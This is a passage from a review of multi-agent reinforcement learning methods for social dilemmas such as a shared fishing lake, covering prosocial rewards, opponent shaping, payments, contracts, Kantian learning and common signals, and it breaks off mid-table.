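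The evidence for strong but incomplete concern is better than the evidence for diversity. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and the median agent's return was higher in varied populations. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best varied populations also differed from the uniform ones in their average target. At 45°, the only average that both kinds shared, variety made little difference to the total return. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a higher median return only in Harvest, and only when the average target was high.

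Both this reward and inequity aversion depend on rewards that agents have already received. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses expected future rewards instead, so agents seek higher future rewards for others and a more equal distribution of future rewards.

### Several ethical principles at once

Raising total welfare can conflict with reducing inequality. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) presents PriENE, a method that combines both aims. After each action, PriENE checks whether the action raised total welfare, whether it helped the worst-off agent and whether it reduced inequality. Each check produces a positive, negative or neutral signal, and the agent adds the average of the three to its ordinary reward.

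The test is a berry harvest in which each agent can collect only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to one another, and may die. Woodgate and Ajmeri compared PriENE with societies whose agents had only the ordinary reward or added a single principle:

| Society | Inequality (Gini) | Berries of the worst-off | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|
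| Own reward only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.1 |
| Total welfare | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.1 |
| Worst-off first | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.5 |
| Equality | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.8 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.6 |

PriENE had the lowest inequality and came second on the other two measures. Its worst-off agent had about a third more berries than the worst-off agent in the selfish society, though its best-off agent still had more than twelve times as many as its worst-off. Its inequality score was only 0.01 lower than the equality principle's, and the published results are preliminary averages with no measure of variability.

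Surprisingly, agents that pursued total welfare did not achieve the highest total, and agents that prioritised the worst-off barely helped them. One likely reason is that the signals record only the direction of a change, not its size. An action that saves a starving agent counts no more than one that gives it a single extra berry, so none of these agents maximised the quantity specified by its principle.

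### Valuing another's position as one's own

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, dropped the assumption that an agent can see what others earn. Their Empathic DQN applies the golden rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you". The agent learns ordinary action values Q from its own experience. After each step, it also constructs the situation s* in which the two agents have swapped places, and uses Q to estimate what that situation would be worth to itself. It chooses actions with a second set of values, which it trains towards

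k [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ] + (1 − k) γ max Q(s*, a′)

where k is its selfishness. At k = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random, and either could harm the other in a collision. The selfish robot often harmed the cat, which also removed the only danger to the robot. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. Their reward did not explicitly include the cat's safety, but they had learned that collisions were bad for themselves.

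In the other test, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first is worth 1 to its collector, and each further one is worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4, while a split of five and four is worth 7.4 in total. The division was most equal at k = 0.5, and at k = 0.25 the robot took less than the human. The robot's guess was right because the experimenters gave both the same reward. A robot that values being plugged into a wall socket would be wrong to guess that a cat values it too. The experimenters also programmed the swap by hand, gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of view, and included only one other agent.

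### Leaving the world usable for others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count what others can still achieve after the agent has finished. The agent's final reward becomes

α₁ r + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

where s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, V(s′) is the return that a possible successor can expect from there, and P(V) is the probability of that successor. The agent therefore doesn't need to know who comes next, only what they might want. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weights on itself and others.

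The main test is a small world with a workshop and a single key. In one version, two agents act at the same time, and each must make a box and leave. If the first leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90. With α₁, the coefficient on its own score, at 1, the first agent therefore returns the key once α₂, the coefficient on the second's score, exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. This lowers the first agent's score by another 8 and raises the second's by 8, so the total stays at −58. In the version where the agents take turns, large coefficients made the first agent carry extra materials to the workshop for the second, which could have fetched them itself for no larger penalty.

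The average over possible successors is only one criterion. In another example, an agent plays with a doll and must decide where to leave it:

- By the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others.
- By the worst case, it leaves the doll where the agent furthest away has the shortest walk.
- If it gets no credit for improvements and only loses reward for harm, it puts the doll back where it was, because any move would inconvenience somebody.

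A fourth criterion uses the expected return of whichever identified agent would be worst off. Under all of these rewards, an agent that expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind may avoid finishing. The researchers prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent has some policy that is certain to finish.

### Penalties based on future tasks

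An agent can also avoid some harm without considering anyone else. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later, where each task is to reach a randomly chosen state. An agent that breaks a vase can never again reach a state with the vase intact, so it loses part of this reward. In their tests, an agent without this reward broke a vase on its shortest path and pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The agent with the reward did neither when it could calculate the reward exactly.

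In a simulated sushi restaurant, this reward led the agent to take a dish off a conveyor belt before it reached a customer, because the customer would eat it and so rule out any future task that involved the dish. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent with one that does nothing, and counted only the tasks that would still be possible in that case. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the comparison reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 instances per run, though the agent still pushed the box into the corner in about a fifth of runs.

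Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that, without discounting, the simple future-task reward is a special case of one of their rewards, in which every possible successor is the agent itself. But an agent that takes the only key can still use it, so concern for its own options gives it little reason to put the key back. The comparison with doing nothing also has a drawback when the other four fishers would empty a shared lake anyway. Tasks that need live fish then don't count, so the penalty no longer discourages the fifth fisher from joining in.

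### Knowing and comparing others' rewards

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a running total of everyone's rewards. Outside a simulation, that information may be private or may not exist as a number. If agents report it themselves, those that exaggerate their losses will get more help.

An agent that does not know other agents' rewards can guess them by projecting its own values, as in Empathic DQN, by inferring goals from behaviour, or by averaging over several possibilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that observation, simulation or surveys could supply the probabilities needed for averaging, but their experiments use assumed probabilities, and they acknowledge that wrong ones could make a harmful policy look safe. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) pursues cooperation between agents that cannot observe one another's rewards.

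Even an agent that knows everyone's rewards must still decide how to compare them. Multiplying Ann's reward by ten doesn't change her best policy, but an agent that adds Ann's and Ben's rewards will now work mostly for Ann. The angle in social value orientation stays the same if all rewards grow tenfold, but not if only one person's does. A designer can put everyone on a common scale, or maximise the product of returns, which gives the same best policy whatever units each person's reward is in, but each choice is a judgment about whose gains matter. Tons of fish may be easier to compare than welfare, but comparing tons ignores that a ton matters more to a hungry family than to a rich one.

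### Choosing the weights

In another example from *Be Considerate*, the agent's behaviour changes with the weight it gives to someone else's welfare. The shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 in reward whenever someone walks through. With no weight on the owner, the agent crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks round. With a weight of 10, it puts up a fence, which lowers its own reward by 50 and forces a third agent to take the longer route as well. The weights could also favour one group over another, or reward harm if they were negative.

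Willis and colleagues' thresholds offer a partial answer, since a designer can look for the least sharing that resolves the dilemma. That settles how much concern the group needs, but not whether everyone deserves equal concern. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 98 moral dilemmas for learners, ranks norms strictly and derives the weights from the ranking. In one dilemma, the agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one person to their death to save the five. If "do not personally harm anyone" ranks above "minimise deaths", the agent should divert the trolley. If the order is reversed, it should push the person. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) trains character traits instead, but here too someone has to make the moral choice, because the designer supplies the conception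 of flourishing towards which the agents adjust their traits.

### Exploitation

Suppose four agents with a team reward share the lake with a selfish agent that takes 20 tons every month. The four can keep the lake full by cutting their catches to 7.5 tons each, and their reward favours this because the total catch stays at 50 tons. If the selfish agent takes 50 tons, their best response is to stop fishing. Agents that care only about the total catch will always make up for another agent's overfishing by catching less, so the selfish agent gains by overfishing.

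Hughes and colleagues found a similar weakness in guilty agents. They call these agents "quite exploitable", since groups did well in Cleanup only when most of their members were guilty. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that a selfish policy earned more for its user than a cooperative one, no matter how many of the other agents cooperated. So if different owners supply the agents, each owner gains by making its own agent selfish, even though all the owners would do better if none of them did.

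A designer who controls every agent can avoid this by giving them all the same reward. Otherwise the group needs some defence, such as the fines that envious agents impose, although these take away a lot of reward. An agent could also make its concern conditional, for example by valuing others' catches only while they hold back too, but it would then need to know who is holding back, which it cannot tell from a falling fish stock.

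## Simulations: reciprocity, payments and contracts between agents

Conditional cooperation is easier between two agents than among five, because each of the two can see what the other did. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting against such a player brings a gain in one round and a loss in the next, so a patient partner does best by cooperating, even if it cares only about its own return. Payments and contracts also leave each agent self-interested but change which action gives it the highest return.

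### How LOLA arrives at tit-for-tat

Ordinary learners usually end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule called LOLA, in which each agent takes into account how its own policy affects what the other agent learns. In their version of the game, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

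Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, the numbers that training adjusts. Each policy here has five: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns, and both depend on both policies. A naive learner treats θ₂ as fixed and moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest. A LOLA agent looks one step further:

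1. It calculates the step that the other agent would take as a naive learner, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step.
2. It estimates its own return after that step, which is roughly V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. It calculates how Δθ₂ would change if its own policy were slightly different. This is called differentiating through the other agent's learning step.

The resulting update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ]

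where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term is the naive learner's. The second multiplies what the agent would gain from each change in the other's policy by its power to bring that change about.

Suppose the LOLA agent cooperates with probability p after the other has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected, while the other cooperates at some fixed rate. The naive term lowers both p and d, because cooperating costs 1 and the other's behaviour seems not to depend on it. But each time the other agent cooperates, it pays 1 and gains 2γ(p − d) in the next round. It therefore learns to cooperate more if

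2γ(p − d) > 1

At γ = 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used, p must exceed d by about 0.52. The second term pushes p up and d down. If η is large enough for this term to outweigh the naive term, p approaches 1 and d approaches 0, which is tit-for-tat.

Over 50 training runs with exact calculations, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 points a round. Naive pairs did so 21 per cent of the time and averaged −1.98, close to the score for constant defection. The researchers also tested the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent each get 1 point for taking any coin and lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

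### What LOLA has to know

The last factor in the update has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. Two policies with five parameters each give 25 entries, but two networks with 10,000 parameters each give 100 million. Software can avoid storing them all, but differentiating through another network's learning still takes a lot of computation. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) therefore reused LOLA's published scores in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* instead of running LOLA. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment, which instead adds a correction to ordinary PPO training and can handle more than two agents.

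LOLA also needs the other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. When Foerster and colleagues' agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour, the share of coins they picked up in their own colour fell to about 60 per cent. When two LOLA agents interact, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to influence the other's learning without having to adapt in turn. This behaviour can move the pair away from a stable solution.

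Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without giving agents knowledge of their partner's learning rule. Their agents chose each action from the whole history of a 100-round game. In training, they played half of their games against another learner and half against fixed policies drawn at random, and had to work out from the play what kind of partner they faced. They learned to adapt to a partner within a single game, which made them open to extortion, since a new agent could train against a frozen copy and push it into cooperating on unequal terms. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that knew from the start whom they faced, ended in mutual defection.

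Tit-for-tat punishes the player who defected, but on the lake, a fisher who responds to a low stock by catching more hurts all four others, three of whom may have done nothing wrong. Reciprocity also cannot deter a boat that visits once and never returns.

### Learning to pay

An agent that cannot punish a partner selectively may still be able to pay one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second network, which observes what the others do and decides how much reward to give each of them. Treating a payment as one more action works poorly, because the recipient changes its behaviour only after many rounds of learning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. Their method, LIO, therefore trains the payment network separately:

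1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, using its own reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play again with the new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment network to raise its own reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

Like LOLA, the last step differentiates through the recipient's learning.

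In the two-player Escape Room, one agent must lose 1 point by pulling a lever before the other can earn 10 by leaving through a door. Ordinary learners either stayed put or went to the door, and ended with negative rewards. LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, because the one that left gave part of its reward to the one that pulled the lever. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner part of its reward.

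The Cleanup result is weaker evidence than it looks. *D3C* (2020) points out that the apples regrew quickly and the agents could face in only one direction, and it found that ordinary learners also did nearly as well as possible on this version. In very small games, ordinary learners can also discover payments. *History Matters* (2026) describes two Q-learners that take turns being able to help each other. After 5,000 episodes without payments, neither ever helped. With payments, each paid the other one unit for helping, and both always helped.

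LIO's payments differ from money in two ways. The charge for paying affects only the payment network and never reduces the reward from which the payer's own policy learns, and recipients cannot refuse a payment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate, but when one LIO agent played an ordinary learner, it defected and induced the learner to cooperate. That pair's joint reward from the game was about −3, worse than the −2 from mutual cooperation.

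### When the size of rewards changes

MATE has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which may be too small if all rewards increase. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, a token must be worth at least 1, and if every payoff grows tenfold, it must be worth at least 10. Altmann and colleagues' later method, DRIVE, derives the payment from the rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

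If a defector keeps exploiting a cooperator, the defector's reward is 0 and the cooperator's average is −3, a difference of −3. After the exchange, the defector has −3 and the cooperator has 0. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does, and multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number does not change that.

Altmann and colleagues tested four ways of changing rewards during training, including a steady rise and a gradual decay, with 20 runs each. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and an orchard game with twelve. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation under three of the four changes. Under the fourth, its cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero, but it later recovered. LIO maintained cooperation only in the four-player Coin Game, and MATE did so only in the orchard game when rewards rose steadily. When rewards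 did not change, MATE did about as well as DRIVE in the larger games.

DRIVE depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a neighbour could invent a low figure to penalise an innocent agent. With more than two agents, DRIVE also creates reward. If all five fishers have averaged 10 tons and one then lands 20, the overfisher's reward falls to 10 and each of the others' rises to 20. The rewards total 90, although the fishers landed only 60 tons. These rewards work as a training signal, but the fishers could not make such payments out of their catch.

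### Binding contracts

In a game that will not be repeated, a self-interested agent gains nothing by making a voluntary payment after the other agent has acted, so its promise to pay is not believable. Better learning cannot remove this weakness. *CoopEval* (2026) cites an economic result that even binding promises fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player makes them unilaterally.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents sign a contract before play. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. The transfers always sum to zero, and the rule may include a transfer in return for signing. If every agent accepts, the rule applies automatically for the rest of the game; otherwise they play without it. Agents that have signed may still take any action, but some actions now earn them less reward.

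In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose a defector must pay the other player 1.5 under a contract. When only one player defects, both get −1.5. Cooperating is then always better than defecting, because it gives −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Both players sign, because without the contract they would defect and get −2 each.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this for Markov games. With contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total return. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. The proof assumes that everyone can observe the state and all actions, that agents can write transfers of almost any size and detail, and that nobody can break the contract.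 It also allows only one agent to propose contracts. If two or more can, an agent may hold out for a better deal under another's proposal, and total return can fall below the maximum.

The contracts in the theorem can also be unfair, because the proposer needs to offer the others only what they would get without a contract. Suppose the five fishers would otherwise empty the lake and get 20 tons each. At γ = 0.9, a combined catch of 50 tons a month forever is worth 500 tons. The proposer can keep 500 − 4 × 20 = 420 tons and leave each of the others with 20. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may reduce the total.

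In experiments with two, four and eight agents, standard training with contracts worked well in simple games but poorly in Cleanup with larger groups. The researchers then trained agents in two stages. The agents first learned the value of randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In almost every orchard, Cleanup and traffic test, the group then earned at least as much as a single controller that chose everyone's actions. In the traffic game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1, so the ambulance can pay the cars to let it through and still gain. However, the researchers had written most of each contract themselves. In the orchard, for example, they had already identified the harmful action, eating an apple with few other apples nearby, and the agents settled only its price.

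### A contract for the lake

On the lake the harmful action is a catch above 10 tons. A fisher that took 20 tons came out 6 tons ahead when all five shared the next month's loss. A contract could charge a fixed amount for each ton above 10 and divide it equally among the other four:

| Charge per ton above 10 | Overfisher's net gain | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −2.5 |
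| 1.6 | −10 | 0 |

A charge of 0.6 tons removes the gain from overfishing, and a higher charge makes overfishing unprofitable. If next month's fish count for only 0.9 as much, the break-even charge rises to 0.64. Fully compensating the other four fishers takes a charge of 1.6. If those four are going to empty the lake anyway, a charge just above 0.6 is too low to deter the fifth, which loses no future catch by taking one more ton. It pays the charge and loses its quarter of the charge that the others would have paid on that ton, so taking the ton is profitable as long as the charge is below 0.8 (1 − 1.25 × 0.8 = 0). Above 0.8, all five emptying the lake is no longer an equilibrium.

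Somebody has to weigh each boat's catch, and the charge, like a fine, must be higher if inspectors miss some of the excess. Transfers are still less wasteful than sanctions, which leave both the punisher and the punished worse off, as *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes. Transfers work best for things that keep their full value when they change hands, such as fish. *CoopEval* gives the counterexample of an object with sentimental value to its owner, which may be worth little to anyone else.

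### Regulation by predicting rewards

A regulator may recognise a good outcome without knowing which action to charge for. Caftory and colleagues address this with MARP, a method that resembles training language models on human feedback. Five agents play a full game in the orchard, and a formula scores the whole game, for example by total harvest. A shared network then learns to predict a reward for each step an agent takes, so that these rewards add up to more in games with higher scores. Each agent trains on its own predicted rewards, which are based only on what it can see, and never receives the group's score.

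PPO agents that were each rewarded for the apples they ate themselves stripped the orchard, and it never recovered. With MARP, the agents reached stable cooperation. In one of MARP's two versions, the network predicted a lower reward for eating an apple with no others around it, although nobody had programmed that rule. When the researchers scored games by total harvest multiplied by equality, the agents shared more equally without harvesting less. The evidence comes from five runs in a single game, and the scores came from an exact formula, which is more consistent than human judges would be.

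Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used a similar method to help groups survive disturbances. They ranked 500 games between two randomly acting agents by how well each group coped when apples suddenly disappeared, and inferred a reward that would give the same ranking. They then trained agents on this reward plus the agents' own consumption. In tests with three new disturbances, these agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of games, less often than agents with ordinary rewards. In a larger orchard with four agents, they did so in 6 of 50 games, while ordinary PPO agents did so in 25. The best version relied on six features the researchers chose by hand, such as the number of apples left.

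In both studies the designer replaces every agent's reward, so the agents no longer pursue their original interests. A fishing company that trains its own agent could ignore the predicted reward and keep maximising its catch, unless a regulator turned the prediction into an actual charge.

### Partners that cannot answer back

An agent that can influence how others learn can exploit them as well as cooperate with them. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule, DUOS, that uses only an agent's own experience and payoffs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of DUOS ended up cooperating in 99.8 per cent of rounds. Against a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4 per cent of the final rounds, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. When the researchers reran the games with DUOS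 fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so its earlier cooperation came from the way DUOS kept changing its policy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports similar exploitation by language models.

The two results can't be compared directly, because DUOS's training goal depended on its partner. DUOS was trained to maximise its own return against a naive learner, but the average of both returns when playing a copy of itself. LOLA gives better evidence that an agent is safer if it can respond in kind, since every LOLA agent pursues only its own return. In a separate test by Foerster and colleagues, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 a round against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54, while two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −1.04 each. Contracts also favour agents with bargaining power, since an agent that would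 get nothing without a contract will accept one that gives it almost nothing.

People outside the game have even less protection. A contract can maximise the five fishers' joint catch and still ruin a village downstream, because the theorem covers only the players' returns. The villagers could pay the fishers to leave more fish in the water, as the ambulance pays the cars, but only if they have something to pay with. People who fish the lake in fifty years cannot make an offer now, so they have to rely on agents that care about their successors or on rules that somebody else enforces.

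## Simulations: shared rules and learned norms

A fisher can work out the rule "take 10 tons from a full lake" by choosing the catch it would prefer if all five fishers had to take the same amount. It doesn't need to care about the other four, pay them or see what they catch. But the rule protects the lake only if the others follow it too, so agents also need ways to learn a group's existing rules and enforce them on one another.

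### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer built a theory of cooperation on the question of which action an agent would want everyone to take. The name comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will to become universal laws. In a symmetric game, where all players have the same actions and payoffs, the action a* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if

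r(a*, a*, …, a*) ≥ r(a, a, …, a) for every action a

where r is the payoff each player gets when all of them act alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, so the Kantian equilibrium is to cooperate. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, a player asks only whether it could gain by changing its own action alone. A Kantian agent still maximises its own payoff and gives no weight to anyone else's. It differs from a selfish agent only in which outcomes it compares.

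Critics object that choosing an action does not make anyone else choose it. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who regards the belief that it does as a form of magical thinking. The objection is weaker for copies of one computer program, which reach the same decision in the same situation.

### Updating only when everyone acts alike

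Bharadwaj and colleagues turned the Kantian question into a learning algorithm, Kant-Q. Each agent keeps one estimate for every pair of a state and an action that all agents might take together. Their version of the lake has eleven states and eight catch sizes, so each agent keeps 88 estimates, however many fishers there are. After each step, an agent sees the new state, its own reward and one bit showing whether everyone took the same action. If everyone did, the agent makes the ordinary Q-learning update. Otherwise it changes nothing. Q(s, a) now stands for the agent's return if everyone takes action a in state s and follows the best common policy afterwards.

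This removes the main obstacle to convergence, which is that an action's results keep changing as the other agents learn. When all five agents take 10 tons from a full lake, the lake always refills, whatever they have learned so far. The other agents affect how often a Kant-Q agent can update an estimate, but not the value the estimate converges to. Each agent is in effect solving a single-agent problem, choosing what everyone should do, so the standard convergence proof applies, provided the agents keep matching on every action in every state. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all agents' tables converge to the same values and that the highest-valued policy is a Kantian equilibrium. If two actions are exactly tied, however, agents may choose differently and fail to coordinate.

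An older algorithm, Friend-Q, considers every combination of actions and assumes that the other agents will choose the one that gives the agent the highest reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each Friend-Q agent therefore defects, expecting its partner to cooperate. Kant-Q leaves out the combinations in which one agent exploits another.

### Shared exploration on the lake

Agents that explore independently rarely take the same action. With eight catch sizes and half of all actions random, an agent takes any particular catch at random one time in 16. All five agents try the same catch, when none of them currently prefers it, about once in a million visits to a state, and training lasted a million steps in total. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore gave the agents the same random seed, so that they all drew the same random catch at every step of training. After training, the agents fished for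 12 months, starting with a full lake, and each always took its highest-valued action.

| Method | Random actions in training | 5 agents: months | 5 agents: tons each | 200 agents: months | 200 agents: tons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | All | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | Half | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learning, own reward | Half | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
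| Q-learning, team reward | Half | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |
| Q-learning, team reward | A tenth | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |
| Friend-Q | Half | 1 | 20 | not run | not run |

With shared exploration, Kant-Q reached the best possible common policy in all five training runs. Every agent caught 120 tons, and none overfished. Q-learners with their own reward did no better at any other exploration rate the researchers tried. The best group with a team reward nearly matched Kant-Q's total catch, but its equality score was 0.70, compared with 1 for Kant-Q. Its agents also caught more than a sustainable share 16 per cent of the time.

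The comparison favours Kant-Q, because no other method had shared exploration. If all agents take the same action at every step, they always match, and Kant-Q makes the same updates as ordinary Q-learning on each agent's own reward. Ordinary Q-learners with the same random seed would therefore have learned the same policy. Kant-Q succeeded on the lake because of the shared random numbers, and the matching rule added nothing.

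The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was a better test of the matching rule, because both agents explored independently and chose at random half of the time. Kant-Q learned to cooperate, while ordinary Q-learners, each trained on its own reward, learned to defect. With only two players and two actions, the agents often match by chance. The rule would also matter on the lake if agents kept learning and exploring separately after training, since ordinary Q-learners could then discover that overfishing increases their own reward.

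### Exploitation and the choice of reference point

A Kantian equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, so a selfish agent may gain by departing from it. Suppose four trained Kant-Q agents share the lake with a selfish fisher that takes 20 tons every month. In the first month the four take 10 tons each and the selfish fisher takes 20, which leaves 40 tons, and these double to 80. The best common catch among the eight sizes is then 5 tons, so the four cut back to that. The five fishers now take 40 tons in total and leave 40, so the lake returns to 80 tons every month. After a year, the selfish fisher has caught 240 tons and each of the others has caught 65.

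Training alongside a defector doesn't help, because a Kant-Q agent never updates its estimates for actions that the defector doesn't take. Its choice may therefore depend on the random numbers it started with. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having the agent test whether the others are Kantian and switch to selfish play if they are not.

The method also works only in symmetric games. If one fisher has a trawler and another a rowing boat, it makes little sense to ask what single catch both should take. Roemer's multiplicative version of the theory allows for such differences. In it, each agent considers whether it would want everyone to scale their actions up or down by the same factor. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, show that the risk of exploitation in this version depends on the point from which agents measure their actions.

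Their game has two players who contribute to a public good. For example, suppose each unit contributed is worth 1 to each player and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. A selfish player contributes 1 unit whatever the other does, because any further amount would cost it more than it gains. Two selfish players get 1.5 each, while two Kantians contribute 2 units each and get 2 each.

When a Kantian meets a selfish player, the result depends on what the Kantian scales:

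| What the Kantian scales | Kantian contributes | Kantian's payoff | Selfish player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contributions | 1.62 | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| The part above the selfish level of 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the Kantian scales whole contributions, it judges its own as if the selfish player's would rise and fall with it, so it contributes too much. If it instead scales only what each player contributes above the selfish level, the selfish player's part is zero and stays zero however it is scaled. The Kantian then sees that its partner's contribution will not change, so it contributes only 1 unit. Two Kantians can still reach 2 units each. Sloev and Lianos prove that a population of such Kantians is stable against selfish newcomers.

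The proof assumes that players can recognise each other's type and that the selfish contribution does not depend on what the partner does. On the lake, a Kantian fisher who fell back to the selfish level would avoid being exploited, but could end up helping the others empty the lake.

### When acting alike is a mistake

In Clean Up, some agents have to clean the river while others pick apples, so a rule that makes everyone do the same thing at once works badly. Istrate discusses a purer case devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each of 20 people may submit their name for a prize, and somebody wins only if exactly one name arrives. Nobody wins if all 20 make the same choice. The best common policy is for each person to submit with probability 1 in 20, but the prize still goes unclaimed about 62 per cent of the time.

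Istrate proves that finding the best common random policy is NP-hard, even in symmetric games with two players. Agents can also fail when several common actions are equally good. If five agents must agree on one of two conventions and each chooses at random, they succeed only one time in 16. They would do better if they could all base their choices on the same random event.

### Taking turns by a common signal

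Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, gave groups of up to 64 learners such an event. Their fishery follows models of commercial fishing. Each agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and, as long as there are enough fish, catches

e × s / (2S)

where s is the current stock and S is the stock the fishery would settle at without fishing. When the stock is half as large, the same effort therefore brings in half as many fish. The agents trained on their own catches with PPO. They could not see the stock or one another, only their own last effort and catch, plus a number that counted up and then started again, like the days of the week. Nothing connected the number to fishing.

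In one run with four agents and four signal values, the first and third agents learned to fish on values 1 and 3, while the second and fourth fished on values 2 and 4. In a sustainable group of four without the signal, every agent fished at every step with about 40 per cent effort. Two agents with three signal values took turns on the first two and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover.

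The signal raised the group's total catch by 258 per cent on average across the settings tested, and by much more in a few. Some of that gain came from groups that would otherwise have wiped out the stock. The signal also extended the range of conditions in which the fishery survived, by 46 per cent on average. The number of signal values did not have to match the number of agents. Groups of 32 agents improved with 16 values and improved more with 48, perhaps because a longer cycle leaves room for rest periods. Agents relied on the signal most when fish were scarce. When fish were plentiful, it slowed learning and made little difference to the total catch.

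Unlike a team reward, the signal does not change what agents maximise, and unlike a contract, it requires no communication. But it does not make every learner cooperative. Danassis and colleagues report that a different algorithm, DDPG, never found a sustainable policy, with or without the signal.

### Why selfish agents follow a signal

Traffic lights show how a signal can make restraint worthwhile for a selfish agent. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, analyses them with the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach a crossing, with these payoffs in a standard version:

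| Own choice | Other stops | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
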